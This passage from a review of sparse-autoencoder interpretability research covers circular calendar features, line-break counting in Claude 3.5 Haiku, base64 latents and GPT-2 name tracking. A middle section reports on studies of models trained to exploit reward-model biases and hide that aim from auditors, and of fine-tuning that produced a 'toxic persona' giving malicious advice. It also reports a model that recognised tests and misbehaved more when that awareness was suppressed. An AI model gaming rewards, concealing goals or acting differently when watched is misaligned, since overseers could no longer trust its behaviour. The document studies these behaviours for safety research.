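A latent adds only one direction to a reconstruction, so an SAE needs several latents to represent a circle. Engels and colleagues expected these latents to have similar directions, which would let clustering find them. They first tested this on artificial data containing two circles. The SAE's 64 latents were spread around the circles, and clustering recovered both circles almost exactly.

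In GPT-2, the researchers divided about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 clusters according to the angles between their decoder directions. Mistral 7B's SAE had 65,536 latents, too many for the same algorithm, so they linked each latent to the two with the most similar directions, removed the weaker links, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters.

They then ran text through the SAE and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, leaving out tokens that activated none of the cluster's latents. They viewed the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In one GPT-2 cluster, the first direction mostly reflected how strongly the latents were active, while the second and third showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Other clusters showed circles for the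 months and for the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for the days and months in Mistral.

A two-dimensional plot might only show two ordinary features side by side. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or never occur together, like two breeds of dog. They measure how close a cloud of points f comes to each case:

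separability index S = the minimum, over all rotations, of I(a; b)

mixture index M = the maximum, over all v and c, of the share of points with |v · f + c| < ε √(mean of (v · f + c)²)

In the first formula, a and b are the two coordinates after a rotation, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. On a circle, knowing the horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, so S is high. In the second formula, M is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line, with ε set to 0.1. If two equally common features never occur together, their points lie on two crossing lines, and a band along either line contains at least half of them. If points are spread evenly around a circle, no such band contains more than about 22% of them. A feature that needs two dimensions should therefore have a high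 S and a low M.

Engels and colleagues picked out GPT-2's clusters for days, months and years by eye, after looking through plots of about 500 clusters. When they later ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the two scores differently, the months fell to 105th. In Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found nothing else that was obviously interesting and irreducible. They don't know whether such features are rare, need more than two dimensions, or were present in plots they couldn't interpret.

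### Using the circle in calendar sums

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

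The researchers next fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day or month in the prompt. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The position on the circle therefore seems to carry most of the information the model uses about the day.

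They had fitted this circle using labelled days, so they also tried the plane they had found from the SAE clusters in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's, which is negative when the change succeeds. In layer 8, the SAE plane gave −2.01, slightly worse than the fitted circle's −2.58. When they used the same two planes in layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the fitted one 0.03. This is some evidence that the SAE had found a more stable description, though it comes from one task in one model.

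The circles also have meaningful positions between the named days and months. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, and "winter" falls between December and January.

### Finding the circle without a dictionary

Researchers had known since 2022 that small networks trained on modular addition can use circles, and Engels and colleagues modelled their calendar questions on that work. Yedidia had found in 2023 that GPT-2's representations of token positions form a helix, and Bricken and colleagues had speculated about curved features that year in their paper on SAEs.

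Someone with these results in mind could have tested the days of the week directly. Engels and colleagues show that this works by applying PCA, without an SAE, to activations on the names of days and months. In many layers, the activations formed a circle along the two main directions.

A small example shows why. Suppose the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are: 1 for the same day, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. PCA then describes the seven points with waves that go around the week a whole number of times. The variance along a wave that goes around k times is proportional to

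λ(k) = 1 + 2 × [0.6 cos(360°k/7) + 0.3 cos(720°k/7) + 0.1 cos(1080°k/7)]

The values are 1.43 for k = 1, 0.32 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 3. Each wave comes as a pair, a sine and a cosine. Plotting the k = 1 pair against each other gives a circle that accounts for 72% of the variance. For this circle to appear, the model only has to represent nearby days as more similar than distant ones.

Ordinary text is enough to produce that similarity. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. They trained word embeddings on Wikipedia. These much simpler models, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based only on the words that appear near it, also arranged the months in a circle.

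The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between two months. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also depends on the season, so these words still indicate which months are close together. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The same theory predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't repeat as months do, and they found one in both word embeddings and a large language model.

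In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which month names appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, applied PCA to these records, and got a circle without training any network. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) have since extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry, and it now also accounts for a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

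With PCA or word counts, however, someone has to choose the words. The SAE clusters grouped the days without anyone naming them. They also grouped the years, which an analogy with modular addition would not suggest. Even so, people had to recognise the circles in the plots, and circles were the best-known example of what they were looking for. The circles for days and months are therefore mainly a confirmation. The curved arrangement of years is a small surprise, since earlier work had found that models represent dates along straight lines.

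### How Llama adds months

A circle can come from word statistics or from what a network has to calculate. Prieto and colleagues distinguish the two by checking whether the items on the circle tend to occur together in the data. In modular addition, every pair of numbers is equally common, so a circle must come from the task. When the researchers kept only the sine and cosine directions in a network trained on this task, it still got 94% of sums right, but it got only 3% right when they removed those directions.

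Engels and colleagues had taken the calendar circles to be "the fundamental unit of computation" in their tasks. In a late layer of Mistral, they also found a circle for the answer, which suggested that the model might add days by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm.

For "six months after August", Llama-3.1-8B instead calculates 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10, then converts 14 to February. As the section on addition described, it uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and calendar questions. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle at the last token of the prompt, where layer 18 combines the two inputs. They found it on the name of the month or day, but at the last token it didn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25.

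Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving the sum between prompts. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied it from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the number, such as 14, and never a month. It sometimes said 114, perhaps because calendar sums are too small to need a hundreds digit. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month.

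This also explains some of the model's mistakes. It fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". Copying the sum from wrongly answered month questions into an addition prompt showed that the model had added correctly in 63% of tests. In those cases, it had failed to turn a sum such as 30 into the right month.

The experiments by Engels and colleagues still show that changing a day's position on the circle changes the answer, but not that the model adds by moving around the circle. It could instead read the day from the circle, convert it to a number and add normally. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral may still add by rotation on its weekday circle. In Llama, the neurons write to circles whose periods match the helix account of ordinary addition, rather than the 7 of weekdays or the 12 of months.

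### Why an SAE splits a curve

Even if a circle is a single feature, an ordinary SAE will usually divide it among many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on how many it needs:

N ≥ C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

N is the number of latents, t the size of the activation, ε the largest error allowed, d the number of dimensions the feature occupies, and k the number of latents that can be active at once. C doesn't depend on the error. For a circle with one active latent at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the allowed error doubles the minimum number of latents. Because latents can't be negative, a continuous circle needs 32 latents to keep the error below 10% of its radius and 315 to keep it below 1%.

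If two latents can be active together, a few are enough to represent a circle, but using more lowers the sparsity penalty. Rebuilding a point at distance 1 from the centre, halfway between two latents at right angles, takes a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. A new latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. Training can therefore lower the loss by adding latents between those it already has. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for SAEs that penalise the total strength of the latents, but not for those that keep only the K strongest.

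Their alternative gives each unit a group of directions instead of one. The dictionary limits how many groups are active, but an active group can combine its directions freely, so it can cover a whole circle. During training, another penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

In Mistral, the main contributions to the months came from 12 latents in an ordinary SAE but only two groups in the new dictionary. One of these groups contained the complete circle in calendar order. Dalili and Mahdavi selected the units for this comparison by their response to month names, so the result shows that their method makes a known circle easier to read, not that it can find an unknown one. The new dictionaries also reduced absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over cases that a broader one should cover, but they reconstructed activations less accurately in matched tests on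 GPT-2.

### Counting characters to break a line

Among these curved features, the strongest case for dictionaries comes from predicting line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict a break, a model has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how long lines can be, and whether the next word will fit. It reads text as tokens and isn't given the length of each token in characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this task.

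Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without looking at an attribution graph, partly to test whether features were useful, and made little progress. Some of their probes targeted a mixture of the current position and the line width, which Haiku represents separately. They didn't expect Haiku to represent the line width only on the line breaks themselves. They also began by looking for each quantity along a single direction, even though Gurnee had been one of Engels's co-authors.

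The attribution graph showed which quantities to separate. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Features for the previous line's width and the position in the current line activated features for being close to the limit. Those near-limit features, together with features for "aluminum", activated features that predict a line break.

Dozens of features in the dictionary seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but the researchers couldn't tell how they differed by reading the texts that activated them. So they wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured each feature's average activity at each position in the line. Ten features covered overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters, and the ranges became wider further along the line.

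Usually two of these features were active at a time, one fading as the next grew stronger, which suggested that they approximated a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. When they replaced the count within these six dimensions, Haiku changed its prediction of a line break. A linear probe for the count had an R² of 0.985, which might have misled someone into thinking that Haiku stores the count along one direction.

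Describing the count as a curve also made it easier to understand how Haiku compares it with the line width. In a simplified version, the count is at angle θ on one circle and the width at angle φ on another. If an attention head rotates the count by an angle δ, the match between them is

match = cos(θ + δ − φ)

This is highest when the count is exactly δ less than the width, so the head can detect when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. If each quantity lay along a single direction, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the limit.

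Haiku's curves are more complicated, but its attention heads rotate them in a similar way. Several heads use different offsets, because one head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. After finding one head, the researchers correctly predicted that there must be others. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary gave a true line break a higher score than another token 91% of the time.

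A further test used the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but in those listings they attend to "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary text, these heads also attended to it, and Haiku became much less likely to predict the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers used it to find an error they would otherwise have had little reason to look for.

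Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into similar ranges, so this curve did not break into ever smaller pieces as the dictionary grew. Some features still split. Three covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, for example, but two of them also depended on the line width or on how close the limit was. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding so many pieces a "complexity tax", and describing the pieces as a curve reduces it.

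The general outline was predictable, since any system that does this task has to count and compare. Researchers had also already found curved representations of numbers and token positions. But the mechanism is a substantial surprising detail, because nobody on record had proposed that a model compares a character count with a line width by rotating one curve against another. Researchers used the dictionary to identify the quantities and where to find them, then worked out the rotation by studying the curves and the attention heads.

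Unlike the work on rhymes, this study includes a failed attempt with simpler methods. Gurnee and colleagues think they probably couldn't have understood the mechanism so clearly without the features. But this was only one attempt by one team, and probes worked well once the team knew what to train them on. Another team might have tried separate probes for position and width from the start.

Evidence from other groups is still limited. In T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open-weight models, SAE features also peak at particular positions in a line, though automatically generated labels often don't describe their role in counting. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which repeats part of the study on open models, reports a result contrary to Anthropic's, so the details may differ outside Haiku.

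## Hidden goals and misaligned personas in fine-tuned models

In the studies described so far, researchers knew what a model could do and wanted to learn how. People who audit a model before its release often don't know what they are looking for, because the problem may be a goal or habit the model acquired in training and seldom shows. In early 2025, Anthropic tried its methods on this harder task, with investigators who did not know what the problem was. This is the closest this literature comes to a blinded test of sparse dictionaries, though the design makes it hard to say how much the dictionaries contributed.

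### Four teams and one hidden goal

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models have biases, so a chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting them instead of answering well. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such biases, including one that favours recipes containing chocolate. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases and then to conceal this aim when questioned.

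The model learned about the biases from fictional documents but was trained to act on only some of them. Lindsey and colleagues later studied the same model and report that it also acted on biases it had only read about, such as reward models' supposed preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem. It seems to have acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a set of habits.

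Of the four teams that investigated, three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. With so few teams, this is weak evidence that access mattered. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

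The result also doesn't show how much the weights, which SAEs require, and the data each contributed, because every successful team had both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the success largely to the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives more credit to the dictionaries, saying that some teams used SAEs to identify the unknown behaviour and trace it to training data. The two accounts are compatible, because a latent can suggest a topic to search for, and here the search could lead to documents that described the biases in plain language.

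*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original audit used an SAE trained on those fictional documents. This helped the SAE, because a dictionary is more likely to have a latent for a subject it has seen in training. Developers auditing their own models could do the same, but outsiders usually couldn't.

Behavioural tests could also expose the model's secret. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to keep it when speaking as the assistant, but not when writing the user's side of the conversation. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans", but this happened in only 1.2% of samples, according to figures that Sheshadri and colleagues quote from the original study. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant worked in 11.4%. At those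 rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of at least one revelation. In the replication, however, the example third-person prompt already mentions inappropriate chocolate in recipes, so its writer must have noticed that symptom first.

Sheshadri and colleagues replicated the experiment by giving Llama 3.3 70B the same hidden aim and training it to resist interrogation. Both methods then revealed almost nothing. The team next tried a public SAE whose training data did not include the fictional documents. One of the 20 latents most active at the start of the assistant's turn also fired on those documents and when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a film recommendation or urging the user to vote.

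An auditor might easily have overlooked this latent. In the original Llama, it activates mainly on technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so its usual meaning would not have suggested a tendency to recommend films. The researchers already knew what they had put into the model when they recognised the latent's importance, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team without that knowledge.

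Human teams can play this game only once, so Anthropic has since repeated it with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to finding the aim, which supports the view that the two work best together. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

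The people who planted the goal knew about it, so it can't be something nobody anticipated. The exercise tests whether a dictionary can lead people to an idea they don't already have. It probably did here, but the same teams might have found the answer with a plain search of the training data.

### Features that were active in every dialogue

Lindsey and colleagues already knew the model's aim and wanted to see how it affected the model's answers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on text that included the fictional documents but no dialogues. In this kind of text, one feature was active almost only where a document mentioned the invented study of reward models or the biases it described.

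They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, once as dialogues and once as plain text without speaker labels. The feature was active in all 100 dialogues but in only one of the plain texts, which asked for a poem, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

"To our surprise", the researchers write, the features were active even when the dialogue had nothing to do with any bias. In the attribution graphs, features for the dialogue format fed directly into them. Fine-tuning had probably tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character itself, perhaps because this was the simplest way for the model to learn to act on them.

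Suppressing the features weakened the biased behaviour. The probability that the model would begin its extra verse after a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the share of samples in which the model told the user to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share in which it told the user to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

By contrast, when the researchers asked the model for the best ingredient to put in soup, ordinary recipe features contributed most of the push towards "Chocolate", and the bias features contributed little. The model was trained directly on this bias, so it seems to have learned a fixed response as well as the general aim. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

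This detail is surprising, but the researchers already knew about the goal, and they found the feature because its texts matched that goal. The detail is also less new than their surprise suggests, because VentureBeat had already described SAE features from the blind audit that were active during innocuous questions. The suppression tests all used dialogues in which a bias applied, so they show what the features do there, but not whether their constant activity affects the rest of the model's answers.

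Someone who knew the goal could have made the same observation without a dictionary. They could have taken the difference in means between the fictional documents and other documents, then measured how strongly ordinary dialogues projected onto that direction. They would have seen the surprising result in the control group if it included dialogues unrelated to any bias.

### Comparing a model before and after bad advice

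Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its trainers did not intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and finance. One model they fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

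Wang and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning must be changing some concept much broader than car maintenance, and looked for it by comparing the model before and after. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o and used the same SAE for every model. (Dictionaries trained jointly on two models can introduce artefacts of their own.) For each latent i, they calculated

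Δᵢ = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

over 44 prompts that tend to elicit bad behaviour. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the original model with each of them. Finally, they selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

The researchers named the latent with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In web text, it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had fired at. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without ethical limits. Steering GPT-4o with this latent made the model answer like a comically evil villain. The misaligned models behaved better when the researchers steered them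 in the opposite direction.

The increase in the latent's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, and it sometimes appeared before the misalignment could be measured. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent was already clearly more active, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

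Many of the other nine latents involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, sarcastic fiction and scathing reviews. Steering the model with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire latent increased factual errors.

These results suggested why the damage spreads. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many characters. A villain or a satirist is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening such a character is an easy way for the model to fit the new examples. This also changes the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as banks.

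Wang and colleagues found these latents using prompts they already knew would elicit the behaviour, which makes the search easier than a real audit. They therefore repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that had increased most. Someone reading those 100 might have become suspicious without seeing the model misbehave. The researchers did not test whether the later steps would work for someone who didn't know which behaviour to measure.

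### The same latents in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison in four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They compared each misaligned model with an aligned version trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject alone would largely cancel out. Of the 200 latents with the largest increases, most had no obvious connection with alignment, but the rest included latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play.

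The researchers picked about 30 latents per model by reading their descriptions, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a latent for harmful jailbreak characters produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with random latents from the same lists, using 50 per model. In Gemma 2 9B, the random latents produced misaligned answers 0.06% of the time on average, compared with 4.63% for the chosen ones.

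This is good evidence that such latents can control misalignment in several families of models. It is weaker evidence that researchers would think of personas independently, because Vetter and colleagues followed the earlier work and prioritized descriptions that mentioned personas, toxicity or sarcasm. Reading the descriptions did help, however. Ranking latents by the size of their increase would have been a poor guide, because it had no correlation with how well they worked for steering.

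Some of the latents don't fit a single evil character. In Gemma 2, the three strongest led to text about dreams of world domination, rigid gender roles, and rhetoric about mobilising the masses. These variations are surprising but minor.

The origin of the personas is less clear. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful latents, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent was not very active after fine-tuning on flawed human-written answers and code. So exposure to villainous content isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, and the persona explanation doesn't yet account for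 why the form of the text matters so much.

### Would a simpler method have suggested a persona?

In work published at about the same time, Soligo and colleagues found a misalignment direction without using a dictionary. Wang and colleagues describe the method as taking the difference in means between a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. The same method also gave separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. A difference in means could therefore control the behaviour in much the same way as the toxic persona latent.

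It is a different question whether the direction would have suggested a persona. An SAE describes each activation as a sum of latents plus a constant and an error, so for any two sets of activations

difference in means = Σ Δᵢ dᵢ + change in the average error

where Δᵢ is the difference in latent i's average strength between the two sets, and dᵢ is its direction. The difference in means adds up everything that distinguishes the sets, and the dictionary splits that total into parts that people can inspect separately.

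Suppose a toxic-speech latent rises by 3, a sarcasm latent rises by 4, and nothing else changes. If their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the difference in means has length 5, and its cosine similarity is 0.6 with the toxic direction and 0.8 with the sarcastic one. The texts that score highest along this difference would include both toxic and sarcastic passages. A researcher who read them might recognise a type of character, or might settle for a vaguer label such as "harmful".

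The total can also include irrelevant differences. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) calculated such directions from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They warn that the directions may partly reflect the answers' content or style, so they used them only to trace which attention heads mattered. They fine-tuned three versions of a small Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found that three of the five most important heads were the same across the versions.

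Replacing the output of each version's five heads with that of the original model reduced the share of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. The test used only nine prompts, but the reductions were larger than for ten random sets of heads. So a difference in means can also lead to part of the mechanism and locate it more precisely than a list of latents does, though it doesn't explain what the mechanism represents.

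Reading what the models wrote may have been the easiest way to arrive at the persona idea. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in text before it answers, for giving bad advice. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its reasoning, as did the names of jailbreak characters such as "AntiGPT". Anyone with access to the reasoning could have formed the hypothesis from these remarks, but they appeared in the same paper as the SAE results, so we can't tell from them which clue came first.

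The general idea was also older. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Joshi and colleagues proposed that a model adopts a more truthful persona in some contexts than in others. Joshi and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning on one set of facts could make a model more truthful about unrelated ones. Emergent misalignment is nearly the reverse, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks.

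The persona explanation therefore mainly confirms earlier persona work and extends it to a new and more worrying behaviour. The role of sarcasm is surprising, because the earlier work gave little reason to expect that training a model on bad car advice would make it more like a satirist. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods of finding directions would have, and that the dictionary immediately gave them hypotheses to test. This supports using dictionaries as a source of ideas, but it is the researchers' impression rather than a timed comparison.

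### Dictionaries in system cards

Some of Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on the testing of new models, describe what its researchers found with dictionaries. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* summarises one case from 2025. During training, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger. They were active when Sonnet 4.5 read emails that researchers had written to elicit blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model's responses mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

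The model's own remarks had already shown that it could recognise tests, so the features mainly confirmed this. They added evidence that the recognition could affect its behaviour, but so did the direction described earlier, which was derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The AI safety feature was the least predictable finding. It suggests that the model associated test scenarios with the writing of people who design them, although a feature's name only roughly describes what it responds to.

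By 2026, Anthropic was also using dictionaries to monitor training. For Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system sampled transcripts from training and checked them with SAE features. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the alignment tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the features were for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Such a system may flag unexpected transcripts, but researchers have named the concepts in advance, so it works more like a set of probes than an open-ended search.

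A more striking discovery in a 2026 audit came from a different unsupervised method. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Like an SAE, the pair is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, but it produces a paragraph of text instead of a list of latents.

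The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. The odd replies would have been reason enough to search directly for mismatched languages, which could have turned up the same examples. The descriptions also pointed to the false belief about the user, which the replies alone did not reveal.

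Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to AI agents in a version of the hidden-goal audit. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without the training data. The method has also supported a dictionary finding. For the couplet about the carrot, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end on "rabbit" before it started the second line. When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and steered the model accordingly, it replaced "rabbit" about half the time, most often with "mouse" or "house".

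Its main weakness is that the descriptions can contain false statements, such as a reference to a king the text never mentions. The researchers therefore give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check their conclusions with other methods. An SAE can't make this kind of error itself, but the people or models who name its latents can make similar mistakes.

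## Unexpected features in small, vision and biological models

Few people outside Anthropic can examine Claude's internals, but researchers have also trained sparse dictionaries on small language models, image models and protein models that are much easier to study. In some of these cases, it is also easier to judge whether a finding was unexpected, because the behaviour is simple or because someone had described the same network, neuron by neuron, years earlier.

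A feature can reveal something new about the model, such as how GPT-2 keeps track of names, or about the world, such as where a protein binds a molecule. This distinction matters more for biological models than it did for rhymes and sums. The headline study was of the second kind, since it used a dictionary to learn about readers. Experiments on a model can settle claims about the model but not about proteins, because what the model has learned may be wrong or long known to biologists.

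### Base64 strings that contain text

Base64 is a way of writing any computer data with letters, digits and two symbols. On the web it appears as long strings that look random. Bricken and colleagues found a base64 latent in their one-layer model, which was unsurprising because Anthropic's researchers had already found a base64 neuron in other small models. But the dictionary with 512 latents had only one for base64, while the one with 4,096 had three, and the researchers wanted to know why.

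One of the three latents activated more on letters and another more on digits. Both made much the same tokens more likely to come next, except that the digit latent gave far less weight to other digits. This difference turned out to come from the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits, so an 8 followed by a 9 becomes the single token "89". A lone-digit token therefore can't be followed by another digit, even in a random string.

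The third latent followed no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Base64 takes three bytes at a time and cuts their 24 bits into four groups of six, each of which stands for one character. A space is 00100000, so three spaces become:

00100000 00100000 00100000 → 001000 000010 000000 100000 → I C A g

The researchers then decoded the strings in the top examples for each of the three latents. Only the third latent's strings contained readable text. Bricken and colleagues ask who would have known that models "distinguish between distinct kinds of base64 strings".

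Probably nobody anticipated that a model would distinguish base64-encoded text from other base64, though in hindsight the distinction is useful because encoded text is more predictable than encoded images or random keys. For instance, every byte of plain English text begins with a 0 bit, so the first character in each group of four can only be one of 32 instead of 64. Someone could have found the same regularity by decoding the base64 in the training data, but only if they had a reason to try.

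The evidence for this label is weaker than the evidence for the letter latent's label. The researchers checked the letter latent against a formal definition of base64 and matched it to a similar latent in a second model (r = 0.85). On the scale that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose, a label that rests only on selected activating examples has weak support. The contrast with the other two latents adds some support, but the third may respond more to a few common fragments, such as runs of spaces, than to encoded text in general. The dictionary's richness doesn't seem to come from the data alone. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary, they got many latents for single tokens and could make little sense of the rest. A base64 feature was expected, so the third latent is not itself a surprise, but its preference for encoded text is a surprising detail.

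### The word "and" in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" as the next word in a sentence where "John and Mary" go to a store and then "John gave a bottle of milk to". In a much-studied analysis, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to several groups of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use that information to make the last group attend less to "John", so that it copies "Mary". Part of the signal between them indicates where the repeated name first appeared, but Wang's team left the question of what form it takes for future research.

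Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) investigated this question in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They rewrote the attention output of layer 5 exactly as a sum of latents plus the SAE's error, then set one latent at a time to zero. Zeroing each of three latents clearly reduced GPT-2's preference for "Mary" over "John". Judging by the texts that activated them, all three fired on repeated names that had earlier appeared before or after the word "and". This suggested that GPT-2 locates the first "John" by which side of "and" it was on, rather than by counting tokens.

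They tested this without the SAE. They ran GPT-2 on an altered prompt, copied its attention outputs at the second "John" in layers 5 and 6 into the original run, and measured:

share kept = (preference with copied outputs − preference with outputs deleted) / (normal preference − preference with outputs deleted)

The first altered prompt used different names and added filler text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". GPT-2 kept 93% of its preference. That result alone could also mean that GPT-2 was responding only to whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. To test this, another prompt changed only the word "and", to "alongside", and the share fell to 43%.

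The test is useful because changing one word did more damage than changing nearly everything else. But 43% is well above zero, so the hypothesis that the signal depends solely on "and" looks slightly too strong. Either "alongside" partly substitutes for "and", or the order of the names matters too.

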